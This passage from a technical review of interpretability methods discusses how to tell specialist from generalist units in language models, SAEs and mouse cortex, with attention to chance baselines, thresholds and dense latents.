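### Excess kurtosis over the vocabulary

For language models, Dravid and colleagues use a measure that needs no categories and no text. It starts from a neuron's output weights, the direction that the neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. Each token $v$ in the model's vocabulary also has a direction, its *unembedding vector*, which the model uses to score that token as a possible next one. The cosine similarity $s_v$ between the two indicates how directly the neuron raises or lowers the score of token $v$. The measure is the excess kurtosis of these similarities over all $V$ tokens:

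$$\frac{\frac{1}{V}\sum_v (s_v - \bar{s})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{V}\sum_v (s_v - \bar{s})^2\right)^2} - 3$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity. The fourth power gives great weight to extreme values, and subtracting 3 makes the result zero for a bell-shaped normal distribution. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and a neuron's similarities follow a normal distribution, except for ten tokens that lie ten standard deviations above the average. Those ten tokens raise the excess kurtosis from 0 to about 1.8. A high value therefore means the neuron's direct effect is concentrated on a few tokens, but it doesn't show whether those tokens have anything in common.

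Kurtosis measures a neuron's output, while selectivity and firing share concern the inputs that activate it. The OLMo-7B neuron whose output direction corresponds to the word "again" had a positive gate on more than two thirds of tokens, so a narrow output does not imply rare activity. Conversely, a neuron that fires only on legal text would have low kurtosis if it slightly raised the scores of thousands of words, or if it affected later layers without pointing towards any words.

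Dravid and colleagues average this measure to compare groups of neurons across models of different sizes, and they describe their measures of monosemanticity as proxies that show relative trends in populations. It matters less for that purpose that the measure doesn't count firings. But excess kurtosis can't sort individual neurons into specialists and generalists in the sense used here, and a firing share can't be calculated from it.

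### A small exercise on GPT-2 Small

A series of posts on the forum LessWrong that includes *A Black Box Made Less Opaque Part 2* used a much simpler score on SAE latents. The author presents the series as a learning exercise, not new research. The design of the first part also appears in a draft, *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, which LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against text that relies heavily on a language model. The draft's numbers therefore deserve some caution, but the method is easy to follow and its weaknesses are instructive.

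The first exercise used 70 short texts, ten in each of seven categories: Python code, web addresses, mathematics, languages other than English, social media, formal prose and conversation. The author ran them through GPT-2 Small and recorded the latents of ready-made SAEs for the residual stream at layers 6, 8, 10 and 11, each with 24,576 latents. The specialist score of a latent for a category is

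$$\text{specialist score} = n_{\text{in}} - n_{\text{out}}$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of texts in the category on which the latent's activity reaches 5.0, and $n_{\text{out}}$ is the number of texts in the other six categories on which it does. The score runs from −60 to +10. For each category and layer, the author took the five latents with the highest peak activity on that category's texts, and named the one with the best score as the category's specialist, provided the score was positive.

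Early attempts found almost no specialists. The author traced this to two errors. The code had diluted the averages by including padding, the blank tokens that bring short texts up to a common length. It had also averaged the model's activity over each text before passing it to the SAE, which needs to process each token separately. Correcting the first error produced specialists for five of the seven categories at layer 6 and all seven by layer 10. Correcting both produced specialists for all seven at every layer. Social media, mathematics and Python scored 5 to 10, while the other four scored only 1 or 2.

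A score of 1 is weak evidence of specialisation. A latent that is active on one text in its category and nowhere else scores 1, and so does a latent that is active on all ten texts in its category and nine elsewhere. The first has a selectivity of 1. The second has a selectivity of about 0.53 if the nine other texts are spread across the remaining categories. The score depends on both how concentrated a latent's activity is and how much of the category it covers. This may partly explain the low scores for languages other than English, where the texts included Chinese, Arabic and French. A latent that responded to all French text and nothing else would score only 1 if one of the ten texts was in French.

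The fixed threshold of 5.0 is another weakness because it makes scores from different layers hard to compare. The highest activity rose from about 13 at layer 6 to about 37 at layer 11, so the threshold was 38% of the maximum at layer 6 and 14% at layer 11. The author calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary but doubts that this matters, since it is the same for every latent.

The exercise did find general latents. The most widespread latent was active on about 98% of texts at layer 6 and about 87% at layer 11, counting activation of any strength. But the search for specialists considered only five latents per category in each layer and kept the best. "Seven out of seven" means that each category had at least one latent with a positive score. It does not show how many of the other 24,576 were specialists or what share of firings they had.

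The second part tested whether the specialists responded to meaning or to surface form. With the help of a language model, the author wrote 241 sets of matched texts, most with three versions, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". The specialists from the first part were mostly inactive on the new texts, even when the topic was the same. The author concluded that the specialists had depended on the wording of the original 70 texts, as one would expect when the same few texts are used to both select and score a latent.

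New specialists for simple mathematics scored 33 for symbols, 31 for words and 29 for prose. These scores are much higher than the first part's maximum of 10 only because the categories now contained more texts. The best latent for symbols was different from the best latent for the two verbal versions. The scoring rule did not favor this result, because it ignored a latent's activity on other versions of the same topic. One latent for arithmetic in general could have scored highest on all three. On average, the top five specialists for different versions of a topic overlapped little (0.13, where 1 means identical lists). The draft of the first part describes a similar pattern, in which a mathematics specialist fired on operators such as "+" and "=" wherever they occurred.

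Taken together, though, the latents did reflect the topic. When compared by the activity of all 24,576 latents, texts on the same topic in different versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for texts on different topics. The author suggests that strongly active specialists may detect surface form while a long tail of weaker latents jointly carries the meaning, but acknowledges that this is unproven. Texts on the same topic also often share words, so some of the similarity may come from vocabulary instead of meaning.

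A third part, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, repeats the analysis on the same 688 texts and adds Gemma 2 9B, a larger Google model. It measures selectivity with Cohen's $d$, the difference between a latent's average activity on its target texts and on unrelated texts, divided by their pooled standard deviation. It also separates the most selective latents from the most active ones. In Gemma, different versions of a topic shared few of their most selective latents (an overlap of 0.18) but 60% of their 20 most active ones. This is consistent with a mix of narrow specialists and very active, widely shared latents. The contrast was much weaker in GPT-2 Small, where the corresponding figures were 0.15 and 19%, though differences between the two sets of SAEs could explain some of the gap between the models.

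Neither of the later parts counts specialists and generalists. That would require scoring every latent, including those that never reach the top five or top 20, and adding up each group's firings over a far larger sample than 688 short texts.

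## Checking that the two groups are not an artefact

A count can show rare, selective units alongside busy, unselective ones, as in the ten-unit example, even if no unit in the layer prefers any category. This pattern can come from chance when units fire only a few times, or from the choice of cut-off. Some units also look specialised in a network with random weights. Even when the selectivity is real, the scores may form a continuum, with no natural line between specialists and generalists.

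### Small counts

Suppose a unit fires at random over four categories of equal size. In the long run a quarter of its firings fall in each category, so its selectivity approaches 0.25. After only two firings, there is a one-in-four chance that both are in the same category, which gives a top share of 1. Otherwise the top share is 0.5. The expected value is

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 0.5 = 0.625$$

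Four firings can fall into the four categories in 256 equally likely ways. The top category's share is 1.00 for 4 of these ways, 0.75 for 48, 0.50 for 180 and 0.25 for 24, so the average top share is 0.53. This average is still about 0.30 after 100 firings and 0.27 after 1,000.

The bias from taking the maximum can distort the figures for a whole layer. Suppose 1,000 units have no preferences, and 800 of them fire twice each while the other 200 fire 1,000 times each. About 200 of the rare units will have a selectivity of 1, while the busy units will all be near 0.27. The average selectivity is 0.55 per unit but 0.27 per firing. This gap is entirely due to chance, though it would normally suggest that busier units are less selective.

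The same problem affects scores based on a unit's top examples. Hamreras, Singh and Orus (2025), in *Position*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and measured the *purity* of 32 units, meaning the share of a unit's top $k$ images that show its most common digit. They also measured purity for the $k$ images with the lowest activity and kept the higher figure. Purity was highest at $k = 10$, but they point out that smaller values of $k$ raise purity even without real structure. If all ten digits are equally common, expected purity is about 0.27 for ten random images and about 0.15 for 100. Their network averaged 0.83 at $k = 100$, which is far too high to be due to chance.

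### A baseline matched on firing count

The remedy is to compare each unit with chance units that fire equally often:

1. Calculate the unit's selectivity from the real data.
2. Shuffle the category labels among the tokens, leaving the firings where they are, and calculate selectivity again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 1,000 times or so.
4. Call the unit selective only if its real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, for example 95% of them.

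If firings come in bursts, shuffling the labels of whole passages is better than shuffling the labels of individual tokens. When a unit fires 20 times in one passage of code, those firings amount to little more than one piece of evidence. Shuffling token by token would treat them as 20 independent events and make the result look far more certain than it is.

Some units fire too rarely to pass any such test. With four equal categories, the chance that $n$ random firings all fall in the same one is $(1/4)^{n-1}$, which is 25% for two firings, 6.3% for three and 1.6% for four. A unit with three firings therefore can't meet a 5% standard even if it is perfectly selective. It belongs in a third group, "undetermined", which has its own share of units and of firings.

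The test must be even stricter when it is applied to many units. Each SAE in the GPT-2 Small exercise had 24,576 latents. If none of them had any preference, up to 5%, or about 1,200, could still pass a 5% test by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A latent would then need at least 11 firings, all in the same category, to qualify.

Another option is to choose each unit's home category using half the sample and measure its share of firings there using the other half. A random unit then has an expected share of 0.25 however rarely it fires, because chance differences between categories in the first half don't carry over to the second.

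### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, built chance baselines into a score for single units. Their index measures whether the inputs that most excite a unit form separate, nameable groups, so it concerns the number of meanings and not the breadth of firing. They applied it to ResNet-50, where each unit was a *channel*, a detector that the network applies at every position in an image. The calculation has six steps:

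1. Find the 50 image patches that activate the channel most. Convert each to a list of 512 numbers with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space.
2. Sort the patches into between two and five clusters, and choose the number of clusters with the highest average *silhouette score*. For one patch this is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the rest of its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The average over all patches is $S$, with negative values set to zero.
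3. Calculate $Q$, the normalised mutual information between the clusters and the image classes. It is 0 if knowing a patch's cluster reveals nothing about its class, and 1 if clusters and classes match perfectly.
4. Compare the average of each cluster with 1,602 short text descriptions. Subtract the similarity of the second-best description from that of the best, and average this gap over the clusters to get $D$.
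5. Recalculate each score on 20 randomised versions of the data. For $S$, rotate the patches' vectors at random. For $Q$, shuffle the cluster labels. For $D$, use unrelated descriptions or shuffle them.
6. Convert each score to a number between 0 and 1, and multiply the three results:

$$\text{PSI} = \hat S\,\hat Q\,\hat D, \qquad \hat X = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_X}}, \qquad z_X = \frac{X-\mu_X}{\sigma_X+\epsilon}$$

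Here $\mu_X$ and $\sigma_X$ are the mean and standard deviation of the randomised scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. A score at its chance level becomes 0.5, so a channel at chance on all three components gets $0.5^3 = 0.125$. Because the components are multiplied, a channel must do well on every one to score highly.

According to the results table, a randomly chosen channel had a higher index than a randomised one 98.7% of the time in the last of the network's four stages, and 94.0% of the time in the stage before. (The accompanying text gives 59.9% for the last stage, probably a misprint, since the introduction gives about 99%.) Channels in the last stage also tended to score higher, with a median above the upper quartile of the earlier stage. Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity increases with depth. But later stages are closer to the classifier's final decision, so their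 clusters may match image classes better, which would raise $Q$ whether or not the channels had more meanings.

The baseline for $S$ has a more serious problem. Rotating a set of points doesn't change the distances between them, and the silhouette score depends only on those distances. Every rotated copy should therefore have the same score as the original, apart from small differences between runs of the clustering algorithm, and $\hat S$ should be near 0.5 for every channel. Yet Gupta and Kumar report that $\hat S$ alone perfectly separates real channels from randomised ones in the last stage. Either the code differs from the written method, or the separation doesn't come from real clusters.

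$D$ also has a weakness. It measures whether each cluster has a clear best description, but not whether the descriptions differ, so two clusters of dog faces could both score well.

The rankings were also unstable. The ranking from 40 patches correlated at only 0.42 with the original ranking from 50. Values of $D$ computed with a different CLIP text model correlated at about 0.21 with the first set. An index this sensitive to its settings can help in choosing which channels to examine, but an individual score means little by itself.

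Gupta and Kumar then tested whether the clusters affected the channels' activity. They chose ten high-scoring channels from the last stage, took images that activated them, and replaced the most active patch. A patch from the same cluster raised activity by an average of 0.15, relative to the channel's usual range, while a patch from the channel's other cluster or from an unrelated channel lowered it. Pasting a matching patch elsewhere in the image made almost no difference at the original position. Another control, which altered a different region, suggested that editing the image did not in itself cause the changes.

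These swaps show that the content of a patch matters. The drop for patches from the other cluster is puzzling, though, because those patches were also among the channel's 50 strongest, and a channel with two separate triggers should respond well to either. The surroundings may explain the drop, since a patch of foliage among columns may not excite a channel that responds to foliage in a forest. The experiment doesn't settle whether they do, so it is weaker evidence for two meanings than it first appears.

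### Cut-offs

The same network can look almost entirely polysemantic or entirely monosemantic depending on the threshold. The 32 units that Hamreras and colleagues studied are in a *tensorized* layer, which replaces one large table of weights with a chain of smaller ones. The units are the numbers that pass from one table to the next.

For each unit, they calculated its average activity on each of the ten digits. They then standardised these ten averages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A unit "fired" for a digit if the result was further from zero than a threshold, in either direction. They called a unit monosemantic if it fired for exactly one digit, and left out units that fired for none. They also trained a control network with ordinary layers of the same width. These are the shares of monosemantic units, averaged over five training runs:

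| Threshold | Tensorized layer | Ordinary layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 1% | 0% |
| 1.25 | 17% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 54% | 55% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 98% |

Only 8 to 17 of the 32 units still fired for any digit at 2.0, so the "100%" figure applies to between a quarter and about half of the layer.

Arithmetic nearly guarantees this result. Ten standardised values have an average of zero, and their squares add up to at most 10. If two digits were both above 2, their squares would add up to more than 8. The other eight values would then have to average below −0.5, and their squares would add more than 2, pushing the total over 10. A unit can therefore pass the threshold and fire for two digits only if one is far above its average and the other far below.

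The rest of the curve is also close to what noise would produce. If we draw ten random numbers from a normal distribution and standardise them in the same way, on average about 6.4 will be beyond 0.5 and about 4.8 beyond 0.75. In the tensorized layer, the average unit fired for 6.49 and 4.74 digits at these thresholds. The units clearly prefer certain digits, as their purity shows, but standardising hides this because it gives every unit's averages the same spread, however sharply the unit distinguishes the digits.

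Hamreras and colleagues conclude that the label "polysemantic" depends on the threshold, and they rightly show results across the full range of thresholds. Readers also need the number of units still active at each threshold and the same curve for shuffled data. Without the shuffled curve, they could easily mistake the rise from 0% to 100% for a discovery about the network.

The most useful plot for specialists and generalists has one line for the share of units above each selectivity cut-off and another for the share of firings that come from those units. In the ten-unit example, both lines are flat between cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.90. A long flat stretch like this suggests a real gap between two groups, while a steady slope suggests a continuum.

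### Untrained networks

Selectivity can be real without being a result of training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token at the start of the network. A third was the model before any training.

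Their main test used automatic explanations, much like those of Quirke and colleagues. For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model used the explanation to judge whether the latent had really fired on marked tokens. In many settings, the scores for randomised networks were close to those for trained ones. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of both kinds of network with similar accuracy.

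This apparent structure may come from the starting vectors that represent the tokens. A randomised network still represents a given word with the same starting vector each time, and its weights transform that vector in a fixed way, so an SAE can find a direction for the word even though the network has learned nothing about language. In a control that gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every occurrence of every token, the scores fell to roughly chance.

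If the input to a single weight matrix $W$ is a sum of a few active directions, $x = Dz$ with most entries of $z$ equal to zero, then the output is $Wx = (WD)z$. This is also a sum of a few directions, though different ones. Heap and colleagues found evidence for a second mechanism. Random two-layer networks produced output that an SAE could describe with few latents even when the input was unstructured noise. They leave open which mechanism matters more in transformers.

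The latents from trained and randomised networks did differ in how many distinct tokens they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, using the same formula as LAPE with tokens in place of languages. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, so latents there were less tied to particular tokens. In randomised models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in later layers, and many latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

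A latent that fires on only one word counts as a perfect specialist when the categories are parts of speech. A randomised network could therefore have a high proportion of specialists, and finding the same proportion in a trained network would not show that training had produced them. Training might lower the proportion of part-of-speech specialists by adding latents that respond to an idea across many words, while raising the proportion of specialists in topics such as law or mathematics.

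The check repeats the whole count on a randomised copy of the network, with a new SAE but the same text and rules. Keeping the size of the original weights makes the comparison stricter, since Heap and colleagues found that such copies resembled trained models more than the models' own starting states did. However, randomised versions scored relatively poorly in the smallest Pythia models, and earlier work on chess, which they cite, found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks. They also stress that SAEs may well find learned concepts in trained models, but their results show that a high average score alone is not proof of this.

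### Two groups or a continuum

Neuroscientists have a test for whether neurons fall into distinct groups. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to recordings from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. *Nature* published the final version in 2026. SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible* reports more than 14,000 neurons, but the details below are from the 2024 preprint, which analysed 13,733.

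All the mice did the same task, turning a wheel to move an image from the left or right of a screen to the centre and earn water. The image appeared on the left 80% of the time in some blocks of trials, and on the right 80% of the time in others. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each neuron's activity from eight variables: the type of block, the side and contrast of the image, the mouse's choice, the outcome, wheel speed, whisker movement and licking. This gave each neuron a profile of eight numbers, one for its sensitivity to each variable.

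If a region has distinct types of neuron, these profiles should form separate clumps. Posani and colleagues looked for clumps with the same kind of clustering and silhouette score as in the Polysemanticity Index, but their baseline does change the distances. They drew artificial neurons from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same number of points, average and correlations between variables as the real data. Such a cloud has no separate groups. They counted the real neurons as grouped only if their silhouette score was significantly higher than the scores of many such clouds, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of regions.

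The baseline was essential because clustering algorithms always return clusters. In one prefrontal region, the artificial clouds scored just as well as the real data, even though the sorted profiles seemed to show one group for whisker movement and another for a combination of image side and choice. The primary visual area passed the test, but some of its apparent groups also appeared in the artificial data.

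Only three regions passed: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and one part of the primary somatosensory area, which handles touch. Grouping was weaker in regions higher in the cortical hierarchy, further from the senses (correlation −0.63). It reappeared when Posani and colleagues pooled neurons from regions across the whole cortex, which suggests that regions differ even where the neurons within them form a continuum. Stefano Fusi, one of the study's senior researchers, says in the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* that specialised neurons exist but are exceptions.

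That summary goes slightly beyond the test, which checks for groups of similar neurons and does not measure how selective each neuron is. The neurons in a group can all respond to the same mixture of variables, as one group in the primary visual area did to side, contrast and choice. A continuum can also include some very selective neurons at its edges. A region that fails the test may still have groups, especially if it had few usable neurons. The preprint reports results only for regions with at least 50 usable neurons.

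The method could transfer to artificial networks with some changes. Each unit's profile would be its firing rates in the different categories, and the baseline would be a distribution without separate groups. A bell-shaped baseline would be a poor choice because firing rates can't be negative and most are close to zero. Real units might appear more grouped than that baseline just because their rates are skewed. It would be fairer to take logarithms of the rates or use a skewed baseline with a single peak. Some artificial networks would probably pass the test easily, since toy models can produce a spike of exactly monosemantic neurons, separate from the rest.

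The mouse study's findings transfer less well to artificial networks. The study classed neurons as generalists by their responses to eight variables in one task, and a neuron that responds to several of them might look narrow in a wider range of situations. The Zuckerman Institute reports that the team wants to find out whether the balance of specialists and generalists changes with the task. The study's model also explained only about 16% of the variation in an average neuron's activity. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit exactly, on as much text as they like.

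The causes may also differ. Anne Churchland, a neurobiologist who helped produce the recordings but not the analysis, suggests in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* that a less structured brain is easier to build because its nerve fibres don't need precise targets. An MLP layer doesn't get this benefit, since each of its neurons already receives the whole input vector.

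## Finding out what the most frequently firing units do

A few units can account for a large share of all firings, so a mistake about one of them matters more than a mistake about hundreds of rare units. The firing rate alone doesn't show whether such a unit is polysemantic or has a single broad meaning. If the unit is a latent, it may also be an artifact of the SAE that doesn't correspond to anything in the network.

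### How often SAE latents fire

In most of the SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, very few latents fire on nearly every input. The median share of latents that fire on more than 90% of inputs is typically between 0.02% and 0.04%, or about three to seven latents in an SAE with 16,384.

Even a few latents can account for a noticeable share of firings. If an average of 50 latents are active per token, five latents that each fire on 95% of tokens account for 4.75 of every 50 firings, or 9.5%, although they are only 0.03% of the latents in the list.

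In the most extreme case, a JumpReLU SAE for a Pythia model, 10.18% of latents fire on more than 90% of inputs. This means that at least 9% of all the SAE's latents are active on an average input, or about 1,500 if it has 16,384. That is hardly a sparse description, and bad tuning of the SAE seems the most likely explanation for most of these frequently firing latents.

The SAE designs differ in how they limit latent activity. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ most active latents on each token, so a latent that fires on every token must be among the top $k$ every time. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per token across a batch. ReLU and PAnneal SAEs penalize activity, while Gated and JumpReLU SAEs also learn a rule for when each latent switches on. Matryoshka SAEs are trained to reconstruct their input from just the first part of their list of latents, which probably encourages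 broad latents there.

| SAE design | Median firing rate of the busiest latent | Score of dominant latents minus the rest (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | 99.9% | +1.7 |
| JumpReLU | 99.8% | +1.1 |
| Matryoshka | 99.6% | −4.0 |
| PAnneal | 99.4% | −3.2 |
| ReLU | 99.0% | −1.1 |
| BatchTopK | 74.9% | −5.9 |
| TopK | 59.7% | −5.1 |

The last column comes from a test of how well a short description captures a latent. A language model writes the description, and a model given only this description ranks three passages by how strongly they activate the latent. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. Zhang and Wang call a latent dominant if it is in the top quarter by average share of an input's activity, a measure that takes activation strength into account.

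Across all the SAEs, dominant latents scored 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. The gap is small, but it persisted when Zhang and Wang compared latents with similar firing rates. They conclude that dominant latents tend to be less monosemantic. The gap is widest in the two designs whose busiest latents fire least often, so frequent firing doesn't seem to be the main cause. (The Gated and JumpReLU results may be misleading, because the default settings left those SAEs with many active latents.)

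A quarter of a list of 16,384 latents is 4,096, and few of those fire on most tokens, so their average score is a poor guide to the latents that fire most often. Scores also vary widely among individual dominant latents. One that fires on commas between list items got a perfect score, while one that fires on certain tags and attributes in XML, a markup format, scored zero. A low score can mean that a latent has several meanings or that its description was poor.

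### Are dense latents a fault of the SAE?

Sun and colleagues call a latent *dense* if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Earlier studies had found many latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, and other researchers had tried to remove them by adding penalties to SAE training. Sun and colleagues tested whether SAE training creates these latents or they reflect something in the network.

Researchers trained an SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B and identified its dense latents. They then removed those latents' directions from the model's recorded activity and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. As a control, they removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents instead, and dense latents appeared again. The results were similar for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents, which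 settled within about 100,000 steps.

If the training method produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new SAE should have had them too, so the experiment is good evidence that something in the residual stream causes them. It doesn't show that the cause has a meaning, because any large signal would probably have the same effect. An SAE has to reconstruct such a signal on nearly every token to keep its error low.

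Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measured this with the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \text{sim}(e_i, e_j)\,\text{sim}(d_i, d_j)$$

where $e_i$ is the direction that the encoder uses to detect latent $i$, $d_i$ is the direction that the decoder adds, and sim is cosine similarity. Two exactly opposite latents score $(-1) \times (-1) = 1$. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the high scores occurred only where both similarities were close to −1.

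The pairs probably exist because a latent's activity can't be negative. To represent a quantity that can be high or low, such as distance from the start of a sentence, an SAE needs one latent for each direction. Suppose the two latents in a pair fire on 45% and 40% of tokens, never together. They carry one signal that is present on 85% of tokens, but counted separately they look like two moderately broad units. Gated neurons have the opposite problem, because one neuron can respond to some text with positive activations and to unrelated text with negative ones.

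### What dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues then looked for the functions of frequently firing latents, mainly in ready-made SAEs with about 16,000 latents for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. Some of the clearest cases track position. Across 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, they correlated each latent's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text, and accepted latents with a correlation stronger than 0.4, positive or negative. One latent that tracked paragraphs did not respond to extra line breaks that the researchers inserted, so it seems to respond to real changes of paragraph and not just to the line-break character.

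In the early layers, many dense latents track a single broad category, meaningful words, which includes nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs but not function words such as "the" and "in". Whether a token belongs to this category predicts whether these latents fire with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No single part of speech predicted their firing as well, except nouns and proper nouns taken together.

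Some dense latents are easier to understand by their effect on the output. In the last layer, 21 of them raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens that begin with a particular character. One fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. A researcher who read only the text that activates this latent could easily find no pattern, because the pattern is in its effect on the next token. These 21 latents are a fifth of the dense latents in their SAE, which implies about 105 in total. Dense latents are therefore only 0.6% of the SAE's latents, but at least ten of them are active on an average token.

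Another 40% of the dense latents in that layer point partly in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. One pair closely tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token. When the researchers removed the pair's signal, the model became more confident, but the effect was much smaller when they held fixed the step that rescales the residual stream before the output. This suggests the model uses the signal to control its confidence. Other latents in the group had hardly any effect on confidence, and their function remains unknown.

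The latents hardest to classify are in the middle layers. They fire on long stretches of text, and what they respond to changes from one document to the next. In one text, a latent in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino while its opposite fired on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents fired on healthcare and on a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair may work as a register, where the model keeps track of the current topic.

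Sun and colleagues tested this by pushing the model's activity towards one latent or the other while it continued a text. A language model then judged which latent's examples from the same document the continuation resembled more. For several pairs, when the push changed this judgement, it usually did so in the expected direction (81.5% of the time for one pair in layer 13). When the examples came from other documents, the judge rated 53% to 80% of cases unclear, compared with 2% to 5% when they came from the same document. Such a latent looks monosemantic within a single document but polysemantic in a sample that mixes documents. If the register idea is right, it has one function across all of them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these latents could instead represent an abstract property that nobody has managed to name.

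More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained. Some may be generalists without a single meaning, each a noisy mixture of many rare signals. Others may mix two real dense signals, because SAE training does little to separate signals that are both present on most tokens. Even some of the classified latents lack a known meaning. One group points along the direction in which the model's activity varies most, and Sun and colleagues couldn't interpret most of its latents from the text. Dense latents therefore aren't faults in general, but there is evidence of a single meaning for only some of them.

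### Seven neurons in GPT-2 Small

Neurons are part of the network itself, so a frequently firing neuron can't be a fault of an SAE, and the only question is whether it has one meaning. Balogh found seven neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that fire on 79% to 91% of tokens, and calls them *consensus neurons*. An earlier paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026), described the same seven neurons, also on about 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, so the two accounts can serve as a check on each other.

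| Neuron | Role in *Darkness Visible* | Earlier label | Rate in *Darkness Visible* | Earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Continuing a clause | General punctuation | 88.4% | 78% |
| 2361 | Syntactic elaboration | Subordinate clauses | 84.1% | 72% |
| 2460 | Relations, as in prepositional phrases | Content words | 86.0% | 79% |
| 2928 | Sequences and lists | None | 91.4% | 87% |
| 1831 | Continuing a topic | None | 81.0% | 69% |
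| 1245 | Argument structure (who does what) | None | 85.5% | 79% |
| 2600 | Concrete reference, such as dates and names | None | 79.2% | 57% |

The earlier rates follow from that paper's counts of how often pairs of neurons fire together. They are lower because the earlier paper counted a neuron as firing only when its activity was above 0.1, while *Darkness Visible* also counted activity below −0.1, which is possible because GPT-2's activation function dips to about −0.17. The difference is largest for neuron 2600, which fires on over three quarters of tokens under the *Darkness Visible* rule and just over half under the earlier one.

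The roles are based on how often each neuron fires on different classes of token. Each neuron's rate had to differ more than tenfold between its highest class and its lowest, so the selectivity does seem real. The labels are much less certain. Neuron 2460 was first labelled a neuron for content words, but its later label is based on words such as "an", "into" and "per", which are function words. Neuron 2's label changed from punctuation to the continuation of a clause. Balogh acknowledges in the earlier paper that nobody had independently validated the labels.

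High firing rates also make these roles hard to test by example. Neuron 2928 fires on ordinal numbers and lists, but it fires on nine out of ten tokens, and most text isn't a list. The informative tokens for such a neuron are the few on which it doesn't fire. A better test would use each label to predict when the neuron won't fire in new text, preferably including dialogue and code.

The evidence that the seven work as a group is stronger. In the earlier paper, Balogh counted how many of them fire on each token and compared this with the firing of neuron 2123. That neuron fires on 0.5% of tokens where all seven fire and on 94.7% of tokens where none do. Balogh then drew 1,000 random groups, each with seven frequently firing neurons and one that rarely fires. The largest such difference in any random group was 53.5 percentage points, compared with 94.3 for the real group. An untrained copy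 of GPT-2 Small showed no such pattern.

The seven neurons also tend to fire together where the text is more predictable. Before the last MLP layer acts, the model's most likely next token has an average probability of 0.249 when all seven fire and 0.057 when none does. Six of the seven push the output in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.52 to 0.73. These six may therefore share one broad signal, roughly "this is ordinary text", rather than each having its own linguistic role. Neuron 2600 pushes the output in an unrelated direction, which makes a separate role more plausible for it.

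Neuron 2123, the exception neuron, responds to fragments of words, and complete content words suppress it. Balogh first described it as a switch that triggers extra processing, but *Darkness Visible* compares it to a vote counter, because setting its activity to zero changes the model's prediction error by less than 0.1%. Its activity indicates that a token is unusual but has little influence on how the model processes that token.

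How often this neuron fires depends on the threshold. It fires on 11.3% of tokens when only activity above 0.1 counts, but on 70.9% when negative values count too. For a threshold of 1.0, *Darkness Visible* reports 11.3% of tokens, while the earlier paper reports 6.2%. Since both papers use the same model and the same kind of text, at least one of these two figures is probably wrong.

The seven neurons may still account for only a small share of the layer's firings. Their rates add up to about six firings per token. If the layer's 3,072 neurons fired on 20% of tokens on average, the total would be about 614 firings per token, and the seven would account for about 1%. In an SAE with 50 active latents per token, six firings would be 12%. A few broad units can therefore make up a large share of firings much more easily among SAE latents than among neurons.

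### How SAE training moves firings between groups

The proportions of specialists and generalists among latents depend partly on how the SAE divides up broad signals. In *feature splitting*, a larger SAE replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where one latent is for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another is for tokens that start with a capital "L". If the two together cover the same tokens as a single "starts with L" latent would, the total number of firings is the same, but it is split between two narrower units.

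Splitting doesn't always produce clean specialists. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that when the examples of a narrow concept lie in the middle of a broader one, no combination of jointly active latents in a ReLU SAE can cover the rest of the broad concept without including the middle. This is because each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several latents are all active is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

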